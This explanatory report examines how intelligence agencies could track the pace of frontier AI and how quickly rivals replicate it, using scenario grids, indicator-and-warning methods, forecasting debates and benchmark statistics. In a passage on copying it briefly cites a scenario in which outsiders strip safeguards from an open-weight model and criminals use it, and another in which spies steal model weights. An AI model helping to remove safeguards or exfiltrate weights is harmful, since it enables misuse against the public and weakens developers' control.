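# How intelligence agencies could track the pace of frontier AI and the speed at which it is copied

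## Why intelligence agencies were asked to track AI progress

Intelligence agencies try to warn governments of dangerous events before they happen. One long-standing method is to list the signs that would come first and then watch for them. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman proposed using this method on artificial intelligence in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the US intelligence community (the CIA and its sister agencies) to track how fast the best AI systems improve, how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities and where Chinese investment goes, and to revise the odds of several possible futures as the evidence comes in. Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems inside the government.

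Experts disagree widely about where AI is going, but officials still have to plan. In an earlier interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan called very powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" but declined to call it inevitable, because very capable people argue both sides. Officials also see less of AI than they saw of earlier technologies. Public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but private companies built the leading AI systems and hold most of the knowledge about what the newest ones can do. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

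The idea that governments should measure AI progress is older than the essay. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out that governments manage the economy with figures such as the inflation rate but had nothing comparable for AI. When a problem came up, governments convened experts, which was slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeatedly measure progress in AI research, and the shares of talent, data and computing power that different actors control, so that they could see changes. They had mostly regulation and public policy in mind, and they did not want governments to seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer gets. Sullivan and Feldman give the job to intelligence agencies and want the results used to choose a national strategy.

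### Models, benchmarks and copying

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it behaves. Developers train the model by running it on huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its output. Training the model and running it for users both require compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres.

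The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies sometimes keep their strongest models private for a while, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can lag behind the real one. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as math or programming problems, and score each model by how many tasks it gets right.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. This protects the weights but does not stop distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Replication is a broader term for any case in which another developer reaches a capability that one developer showed first, whether by distillation, theft or independent work.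 The capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching the same level.

### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman begin by asking whether AI will advance to superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged". They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, becoming ever more capable and inventive. Progress is bounded if it runs into limits, at least for an extended period, and jagged if it is uneven, with superb results in areas like mathematics or coding but trouble with judgement, creativity or some physical work. Bounded AI in their sense would still transform parts of science, the economy and warfare, but it would not amount to a break with history.

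They then ask how easily a rival can catch up. Copying might be easy if spies steal a breakthrough, weights leak, engineers find ways to train on older chips, or distillation works well. It might be hard if frontier capability also depends on proprietary hardware, unusual datasets, institutional know-how and a deep pool of talent. They also allow for a mixture, in which the software is easy to copy but the hardware and talent are not.

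Their remaining question is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption because it expects to be able to imitate later. Sullivan (2026) has since written in *The Tech High Ground* that China is running a different race, for production, scale and control of critical inputs.

Two answers to each question give eight combinations.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would face |
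|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Sole possession of the lead, and the problem of how to use it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief window alone at the top |
| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
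| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G |

A sensible policy in one world can be a bad one in another. China races in both World One and World Seven. In World One, superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, so Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public resources, tight coordination between government and companies, and military-style secrecy. It would push export controls on chips as far as it could enforce them, and it would harden weights and data centres against theft and sabotage. In World Seven, progress is bounded and rivals soon have whatever an American company builds, so secrecy helps little. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that it may be better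 there to open-source or widely license safe versions of key systems, on American or allied platforms, and to help finance data centres and networks abroad so that American systems spread ahead of Chinese ones. Export controls would help less and in extreme cases might do harm. A government that prepared for World One but was in World Seven would have locked away the systems it needed to spread, while one that made the reverse mistake could give away a decisive lead.

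Since China behaves the same way in both cases, the whole difference comes from the pace of progress and the ease of copying. Ease of copying alone can change the main task. World Three differs from World One only in that catching up is easy, yet the main task shifts from holding rivals back to preparing cyber, biological and infrastructure defences for capabilities that will spread regardless. Officials also need to know how a rival caught up, not just how fast, because this affects whether chip controls are useful. If China had built its own alternative to American chips and the systems around them, the controls would be close to useless. If it relied on distillation or theft, they could still delay it.

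Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the grid is crude. They write that each question could have a range of answers and that American policy can itself make copying harder or easier. The questions also depend on one another, so evidence on one changes the likely answers to another. Whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and they expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence first. An analyst who estimated three separate probabilities and multiplied them would therefore probably misjudge the likelihood of the eight worlds.

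### The request and its gaps

The essay sets out a planning routine in which officials take the world they think most likely as their base case and test each major policy against it. They also prepare for the worlds where the United States is most exposed, even if those look less likely, and check which policies would work in several worlds, which they could reverse and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. The government keeps a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, uses the grid to stress-test current policy. The intelligence community watches for movement along the three axes and updates each world's odds, and senior officials recommend changes when a different world begins to look most likely.

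Sullivan and Feldman name one kind of signal to watch for each axis: the pace of progress at the frontier, the speed of replication, and shifts in Chinese investment. They do not propose a measure of pace, a number of months that would separate easy catch-up from hard catch-up, or a starting probability for any world, and they do not pick a base case.

These gaps are forgivable in a magazine essay, but an agency would have to fill them before it could start work. It would have to decide how long a slowdown must last to count as a plateau. It would also need a view on the pace of progress before it could judge whether a given lag is short or long. Suppose that Chinese developers match American models after six months. That lag may matter little if progress is bounded, but it might settle the contest if AI systems are by then improving themselves. Sullivan and Feldman write that even a narrow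 lead could prove decisive on the path to superintelligence.

### Indicators and warning

Intelligence analysts have worked on similar problems since the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the Department of Defense for thirty years, traced the practice in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) to the early threats of the Cold War, particularly the Soviet blockade of Berlin. She wrote that small, informal groups began to compile what became known as indicator lists, which set out what foreign states might do before a war. Typical questions were whether an adversary was mobilising, whether its units had moved to forward positions and whether its army was requisitioning transport. When analysts saw a listed activity taking place, they had an indication. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the agencies largely by surprise, and within weeks an interagency Watch Committee,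 which lasted 25 years, was meeting at least weekly to review the indications.

Grabo insisted that an indication, like a symptom, points to what may happen but cannot prove that it will, and that every warning judgement is an assessment of probability, however it is worded.

A long list of evidence can be worthless if every item fits all the rival explanations equally well. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which grew out of articles for internal use at the CIA, gives the standard account of this problem. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it helps an analyst tell the explanations apart. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. In Heuer's procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down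 the side, then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each explanation. The analyst removes any evidence that fits all of them equally, and looks hardest for evidence against each explanation, since it is easy to find many facts that support almost any reasonable hypothesis.

A development in AI is evidence about which future is coming only to the extent that it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose an analyst is sure that a better model will appear next spring, whether AI is on its way to superintelligence or will plateau in a few years. When the model appears, the analyst learns nothing about which of the two to expect, because its arrival was equally likely in both.

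In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, for example, a China that was not racing would still produce a large model now and then, to signal progress and to spur the United States into focusing on the frontier. A large Chinese release is therefore consistent with both racing and not racing, so an agency could not treat it as proof of a race. Likewise, a rival could eventually match an American model whether copying is easy or hard. How long the rival took and how much it cost are better evidence of the difficulty.

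Analysts need to treat missing evidence with the same care. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, the intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer complained that analysts should have asked what they could expect to see if India were hiding preparations for a test. Similarly, a company or state could train a much stronger AI model without disclosing it, and progress could then appear to have stalled in the public record.

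Heuer's procedure ends with analysts writing down in advance what would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain the evidence away when it arrives. US agencies now work under a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to identify indicators that would affect the likelihood of each. It also assigns probabilities to words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. The method Sullivan and Feldman ask for is therefore mostly what the directive already expects of analysts facing a major uncertainty, but applying it to AI progress is new.

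Warning specialists disagree about whether the most likely outcome deserves most of the attention. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) found surprisingly little consensus inside the intelligence community on what warning is, and he argues for a mindset that puts possibilities ahead of probabilities. Grabo had no patience with analysts who always assumed the worst, but she thought that if commanders had been told in early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, they would probably have dispersed the fleet. By that standard, an agency should keep reporting on World One even while it thinks World Seven is much more likely. Sullivan and Feldman's advice to prepare for the most dangerous worlds supports the same conclusion.

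Timing also makes warning difficult. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, and the warnings before each postponement, though valid when issued, led people to disbelieve the last one. In May 1940 the French and the Dutch failed to alert their forces. Anyone who forecasts superintelligence by a particular year runs a similar risk. If the year passes without it, people will take the next forecast less seriously, whatever its merits.

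The analogy with military warning has limits. Armies have mobilised many times, and analysts can study what happened before each attack. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any list of signs that should precede one rests on theory. Grabo also observed that political intentions, unlike tanks and aircraft, cannot be counted and are easier to disguise. Analysts can more or less count benchmark scores and data centres, but whether Beijing intends to race is harder to establish.

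### Who takes the measurements

Grabo thought agencies should mostly let subject experts analyse the newer, more specialised warning problems of her day, such as terrorism and the drug trade. Four bodies outside the intelligence agencies now do much of the public measurement of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's AI testing body. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI, an independent research group, gathers data on models, chips and data centres and combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated chance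 of success, usually 50 per cent.

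## The rival expectations about progress and copying

Forecasters who disagree sharply about where AI is heading can still agree about next year. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who thinks AI will probably transform the world within a decade, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects gradual change like that brought by electricity, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that members of both camps then wrote together for Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement. This overlap makes it hard for an agency to choose signs that would distinguish the two views, so it has to start from the arguments and work out where they imply different evidence.

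The argument over copying is less organised. Sullivan and Feldman give reasons for both sides without choosing one, and some forecasters, including Larsen and his co-authors, accept parts of each.

### AI that builds better AI

*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues, makes the most detailed public case for acceleration. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research so that it can automate more of its own work and move faster. The paper expresses this speedup as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, counting the time it spends waiting for experiments. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, to which the paper attributes about half of current progress,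 with the other half coming from more compute. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. If compute kept contributing at its old rate, a multiplier of 3 would double the overall pace.

Each generation of AI then helps to build a better one, and the multiplier rises again. Over 2027 the fictional systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at every task. In this account, progress eventually reaches its limits, but it could explode first. In one example the multiplier reaches 100, and a field that would have run out of improvements after five to ten years of ordinary research runs out of them in 18 to 37 days.

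Leaders of AI companies describe the same loop. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, according to the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI able to develop its own successor might arrive within two years. He compared it to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself. Both men are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but their company gains when investors believe such forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms with the boldest timelines are often the ones investing most, so the investment does not independently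 confirm the timelines.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since produced a forecast that someone with access to the companies could check. Their milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they track coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds those engineers up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Uplift should reach about 6 by mid-2027. The starting value is uncertain, since the evidence the group cites ranges from barely above 1 to 4. But if 2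 is roughly right, an uplift still near 2 at the end of 2027 would contradict the forecast.

Progress has so far been slower than the original AI 2027 scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put quantitative progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by mid-2026 the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The shortfall counts only slightly against the scenario, if at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the scenario from the start as roughly an 80th-percentile outcome for speed, and a world moving at three-quarters of that pace would still reach automated coding within a couple of years.

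If automation grew but progress didn't speed up, that would weaken the view much more. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could take over more and more research work just to keep progress at its existing pace, as the remaining problems get harder. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 and concedes that it could slow progress more than he thinks if better algorithms depend heavily on having the compute to test them.

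### Limits, unevenness and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists behind "AI as normal technology", think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work. But they expect this to happen "over decades", as Narayanan put it on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, because people have to learn new skills, companies have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied. Narayanan's favourite illustration, which O'Reilly reports, is that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day, although these were a few clicks away.

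They also doubt that a company could build, inside a laboratory, AI that equals top humans at nearly everything. They expect this to require long feedback from real use, at a pace that depends on institutions such as hospitals, courts and factories. They do not expect self-improving AI to be an exception, because a system that redesigned itself overnight would still need time in real use to show whether the new design worked.

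*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, rejects both the slow adoption and the speed limits. Supporters of rapid change argue that very capable AI could adapt itself to an organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer could not do this, so their history is weak evidence against it. But nobody has yet seen an AI system do it on a large scale.

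Steve Newman, a technology writer, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, he sketched the slowest scenario he could argue for. In it, AI keeps improving at well-defined problems with right and wrong answers, because developers can grade the answers automatically and train on the grades, but improves much less at open-ended work. Newman then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole. If AI finishes half of a researcher's work instantly and cannot help with the other half, research goes only twice as fast. In the scenario, AI companies remain stuck at about that speedup, waiting for conceptual breakthroughs that come once every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily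 life as the smartphone, but the general order of things has not changed drastically.

Part of the scenario has already failed. Newman expected models to struggle especially with tasks that take people more than a few hours, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes models completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day. The mechanism may still hold, since software is one of the easiest kinds of work to grade automatically. Other sceptics think the technology itself is limited. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan.

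An agency has to distinguish limits on capability from delays in adoption. Sullivan and Feldman's axis concerns capability. If AI advanced quickly inside a few data centres while most businesses took twenty years to reorganise around it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy, but Washington could still be in World One. Slow productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that superintelligence is far off.

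Narayanan and Kapoor have described some of what would change their minds. According to a participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The two have also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warned against changing one's mind over a single product, even when the disappointing release of GPT-5 won people over to their view. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". That condition is honest, but it means the view could look sound right up to the moment it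 failed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it for warning.

### Why a lead might vanish quickly

A follower can obtain the leader's results through theft or distillation, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Even without such copying, better methods reduce the compute needed to repeat a result. Suppose a follower has an eighth of the leader's compute, which is close to the 12 per cent of the world total that *AI 2027* credited to China. Sarma and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to sixfold a year. If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year and published improvements halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute grows eightfold. It can then repeat the leader's result twelve months later using only public knowledge, and anything it learns from the leader's outputs or former employees shortens the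 delay.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that only a few countries produce frontier models but that many groups are not far behind. The AI Futures Project had imagined a leading company, OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind it, but found in early 2026 that the top American companies were more like zero to two months apart. This is good evidence that secrets do not last long within one industry, but weaker evidence about China, because American companies buy the same chips and recruit from the same pool of people.

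*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which general progress has nearly stalled but a breakthrough is still copied quickly. One company makes an isolated breakthrough in reliable agents, rivals hire away its researchers and learn the method, and an open-weight developer matches the breakthrough four months later. Within a few more months, outsiders have removed the safeguards and criminals are using the model.

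If leads vanish like this, followers should match each new kind of capability within months, using less compute than the leader did. They should match it on held-out tests and in real use as well as on well-known benchmarks. Stricter chip controls should make little difference to the lag, at least at first. If for well over a year only one company or country had a capability that its rivals badly wanted, that would count against this view.

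### Why a lead might last

A model's outputs are easier to copy than the organisation that produced it. Most of the obstacles to copying that Sullivan and Feldman name, such as institutional know-how and a deep pool of talent, are features of the organisation. Pruet and colleagues note that the first developers to reach important thresholds have been those investing enormous amounts in compute. They add that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so if this pattern holds, the first group to pass one threshold will also be the first to pass many others.

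Catching up could also get harder with time. Pruet and colleagues think that only the United States and perhaps China could reach the next threshold if it takes far more compute than anyone has yet used. A leader can also keep its best model for internal use, which leaves followers with only weaker models to learn from. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does this and uses its private model to speed up its research, while China falls behind on algorithms because its weaker models help its researchers less. At the extreme, the first country past the self-improvement threshold might gain a durable advantage, as the journalist Derek Thompson summarizes the superintelligence argument. Sullivan and Feldman treat a self-reinforcing lead that nobody can close as a limiting case and do not assume it.

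The most obvious weakness in this argument is that someone could steal the leader's AI tools. *AI 2027* calculates that if China stole the model OpenBrain was using in early 2026, it could increase its research speed by nearly 50 per cent, and in the paper's scenario Chinese agents later steal the successor model. A single such theft would give the thief both the capability and the means of keeping up, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

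If leads last, the lag should lengthen, first on unfamiliar tasks that followers could not have trained for. The AI Futures Project already suspects something like this. It cites an estimate that Chinese models were about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-2026, but doubts the figure because it would imply a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which the group thinks did not exist. The view that leads last would be hard to defend if a developer with older chips and no stolen weights matched the leaders on held-out tests and kept matching them through the next generation of models.

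### Which signs divide the views

| View | What an observer should see by the end of 2028 | What would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates | Coding uplift at several times its 2026 level; yearly gains on held-out tests that keep getting larger without a matching jump in compute; AI choosing research directions as well as writing code | AI does most of the engineering at leading companies, yet the yearly gain in capability stays flat or falls |
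| Progress is bounded or uneven, or its effects arrive slowly | Large gains where answers are easy to check and small ones elsewhere; research speeded up by a factor of about two; adoption that waits on retraining and regulation | One system learns unfamiliar jobs as it goes and needs little supervision in many trades; self-improvement produces larger gains each year |
| Catching up is easy | Followers match new kinds of capability within months and with less compute; chip controls barely change the lag | A capability that rivals badly want stays with one developer or country for well over a year |
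| Catching up is hard | The lag lengthens, first on unfamiliar tasks; only the developers with the most compute reach new thresholds | A developer with older chips and no stolen weights draws level and stays level |

The growth in uplift comes from the AI Futures Project, and the factor of two comes from Newman. Most of the other entries are inferences from people's arguments, and those people have not committed to them. An agency would also have to define the vaguer quantities, such as "well over a year", precisely before the evidence came in.

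The table omits rising benchmark scores because both camps predict them. The joint essay in Asterisk names tests including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-Bench, which tests repairs to real software. Both camps thought in 2025 that a single AI system might beat human experts on all the named tests by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this because they think such tests measure the wrong thing. A model that repairs software faults at a superhuman rate may still be unable to replace a software engineer, whose job includes much else. Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-author Eli Lifland also see a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller.

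Silly mistakes by AI do not help distinguish the two views of progress either. None of the essay's authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so a widely shared story about a failed booking should not reassure anyone. Heavy use of AI inside AI companies also fits both views, since the laboratories in Newman's slow scenario use it wherever they can. Both views of copying allow for a Chinese model that matches last year's American scores on a public benchmark.

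Both sides can cite AI companies' revenue as evidence. In a 2026 exchange on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that this revenue had overtaken the *AI 2027* forecast and that revenue reflects real-world capability fairly directly. Newman agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was extraordinary for so young a technology. But he thought it was low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied, which suggested to him that businesses were finding AI hard to use. Both readings are reasonable, so the figure should not shift an analyst's view far toward either.

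Newman originally wrote in the same post that the two views of progress lead to the same predictions until AI matches top humans at almost everything. Lifland objected that careful observers would see plenty of evidence earlier, though perhaps nothing obvious enough to change everyone's mind, and Newman softened the claim. Lifland seems right. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, analysts can begin to assess whether automated research speeds up progress and whether gains in coding and mathematics carry over to messier work. For copying, analysts can learn the most when something changes, such as a new chip rule or a company's decision to withhold a model, because the two views then imply different effects on the lag.

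### How the pace changes the meaning of a lag

The capability lag measures time, but a government facing a better-equipped rival cares about how much better the rival's systems are. That gap equals the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project puts recent growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points a year, so a follower four months behind is 5 points behind. If growth doubles to 30 points a year and the follower stays four months behind, the gap widens to 10 points. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier to express how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. A six-month lead is worth six months of ordinary research when the multiplier is 1 and eighteen months when it is 3.

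If the leader accelerates and a follower stays the same number of months behind, the follower must be accelerating too, a few months later. It might do this by copying the leader's research tools or building its own. If it can't, the gap in points grows faster than the lag in months. Suppose both advance at 15 points a year, with the follower 5 points, or four months, behind, and the leader then speeds up to 30 points a year. A year later the gap is 20 points, four times what it was. But the leader passed the follower's current level only eight months earlier, so the lag has only doubled. An agency that reported only the lag would make the change look half as large as it was.

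How much the gap matters depends on whether AI's benefits arrive smoothly. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If capabilities improve gradually as resources grow, the country behind loses little by waiting. If they jump, a small lead might be decisive, and the country behind has more reason to attack the leader's AI programme before the jump happens. Military planning is their example of a possible jump. Some traps in a campaign are visible only to a planner who looks enough moves ahead, so if only one side's AI can plan that far, it can set traps that its opponent cannot avoid. A country with a four-month lead would have this advantage for four months.

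Easy copying could, in turn, slow the progress that followers depend on. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if rivals quickly copied every breakthrough, investors would see the profits disappear and many frontier companies would fail.

A plateau at the frontier would make copying look easier than it was. If the leader stopped improving, a follower twelve months behind would catch up in a year even if copying had become no easier. The gap would also close if distillation or espionage improved, so an analyst would need to know whether the leader had slowed down to tell the two apart.

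## Is the frontier speeding up?

Both main public measures of AI progress show that the best models have improved faster since late 2024 than before. Neither is precise enough to show whether the pace is still rising or rose once and then held steady, and these two possibilities point to very different futures.

Scores on a single benchmark cannot show whether the frontier is speeding up. Because a score can't go below zero or above 100 per cent, it climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Suppose a developer's models gain the same amount of ability every year. Their scores on one test might run 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. The yearly gain in score rises from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7. Anyone who watched only that test would wrongly report an acceleration followed by a plateau.

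### Many benchmarks on one scale

Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method from school testing, avoids this problem by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Its simplest form has one parameter for each test:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the difficulty of the benchmark, and p is the share of the benchmark the model should get right. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model should score 50 per cent when its ability equals the difficulty, 88 per cent when its ability is two units higher, and 12 per cent when it is two units lower. The yearly scores in the example above come from this formula, with ability rising by one unit a year.

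An analyst can also run the formula backwards to find the gap between ability and difficulty, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). For a score of 88 per cent, 0.88 / 0.12 is about 7.3, so the gap is about 2.

Suppose that three models have taken two tests between them.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

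Models A and C both scored 50 per cent, but on different tests. Model B took both tests, so its results allow the other two to be compared. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, Model A's score of 50 per cent puts its ability at 0 too, and Model B's 88 per cent puts its ability at 2. Model B scored only 12 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be two units above Model B's ability, at 4. Model C scored 50 per cent on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. Model C is therefore as far ahead of Model B as Model B is ahead of Model A, and it should score about 98 per cent on the easy test, which it never took.

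The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to more than a hundred models. Its formula gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The formula never fits real scores perfectly, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Epoch AI repeats the fit on 500 resampled versions of the data to get an error range for each model.

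The scale has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and it can't be translated into everyday terms.

This also makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from the shape of the trend. In the simple formula, a straight line in ability means that the odds of getting a given question right multiply by the same factor every year, so the same progress is linear in ability and exponential in odds. A bend in the line could also come from the scale itself, if a point near 140 represented a smaller real improvement than a point near 130. Epoch found a similar break in some other measures of capability, which makes that explanation less likely.

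#### Worn-out tests and leaked questions

Combining benchmarks does not help once the best models get nearly everything right. In the example, Model C should score 98.2 per cent on the easy test and a model two units better should score 99.8 per cent, a difference of less than one question on a fifty-question test.

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If harder tests arrive late, the strongest models all score near the top of the old ones, and the scores will not show a real acceleration.

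Models can also score well because the test questions were in their training data, which researchers call contamination. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it across widely used sets of tests. A combined scale gives some protection if one benchmark leaks, since a model's score on that benchmark will look out of line with its other scores, but it gives little protection if most of the benchmarks leak.

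Held-out tests make contamination easier to spot. If a model's estimated ability on held-out tests is 2, it should score 88 per cent on a public test of difficulty 0. A score of 95 per cent would instead correspond to an ability of 3, and the extra unit may come from remembering the questions or practising on very similar ones. An agency could track that gap for every new model. If the gap grew over time, some of the apparent progress on public tests would not be real. Sarma and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who can see held-out questions and using tests that change every month or generate new problems each time.

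### One jump or a continuing acceleration

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that set records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another through the 13 reasoning models that set records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The older line rises 6 points a year and the newer one rises 14.

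The change had two parts. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. After that, it also rose more than twice as steeply. Non-reasoning models did not start improving at the new rate, so reasoning models probably caused most of the change.

Epoch describes the newer trend as linear, and its data mostly support this. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The pace seems to have increased once and then held steady.

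But the result depends on which start and end dates the analyst chooses. GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025, though by a tiny margin. From then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the latest record, the frontier rose at 18 points a year, which looks like a new acceleration. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, when Epoch took its data, and including those twelve extra weeks lowers the rate to 13.5 points a year. An analyst could therefore use the same data to argue for or against an acceleration. The twelve weeks without a new record are not evidence of a plateau, since two earlier gaps between records, in late 2024 and early 2025, were longer.

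More data would help, but only if analysts decide beforehand what they would expect to see under each explanation. The table shows where the record would stand under four assumptions about the pace after June 2026, starting from Epoch's trend value of 162 for that month.

| Pace after June 2026 | Record on 1 January 2027 | Record in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to 6 points a year | 165 | 168 |
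| Stays at 14 points a year | 170 | 176 |
| Climbs steadily from 14 to 28 over the year | 172 | 183 |
| Doubles at once to 28 | 178 | 190 |

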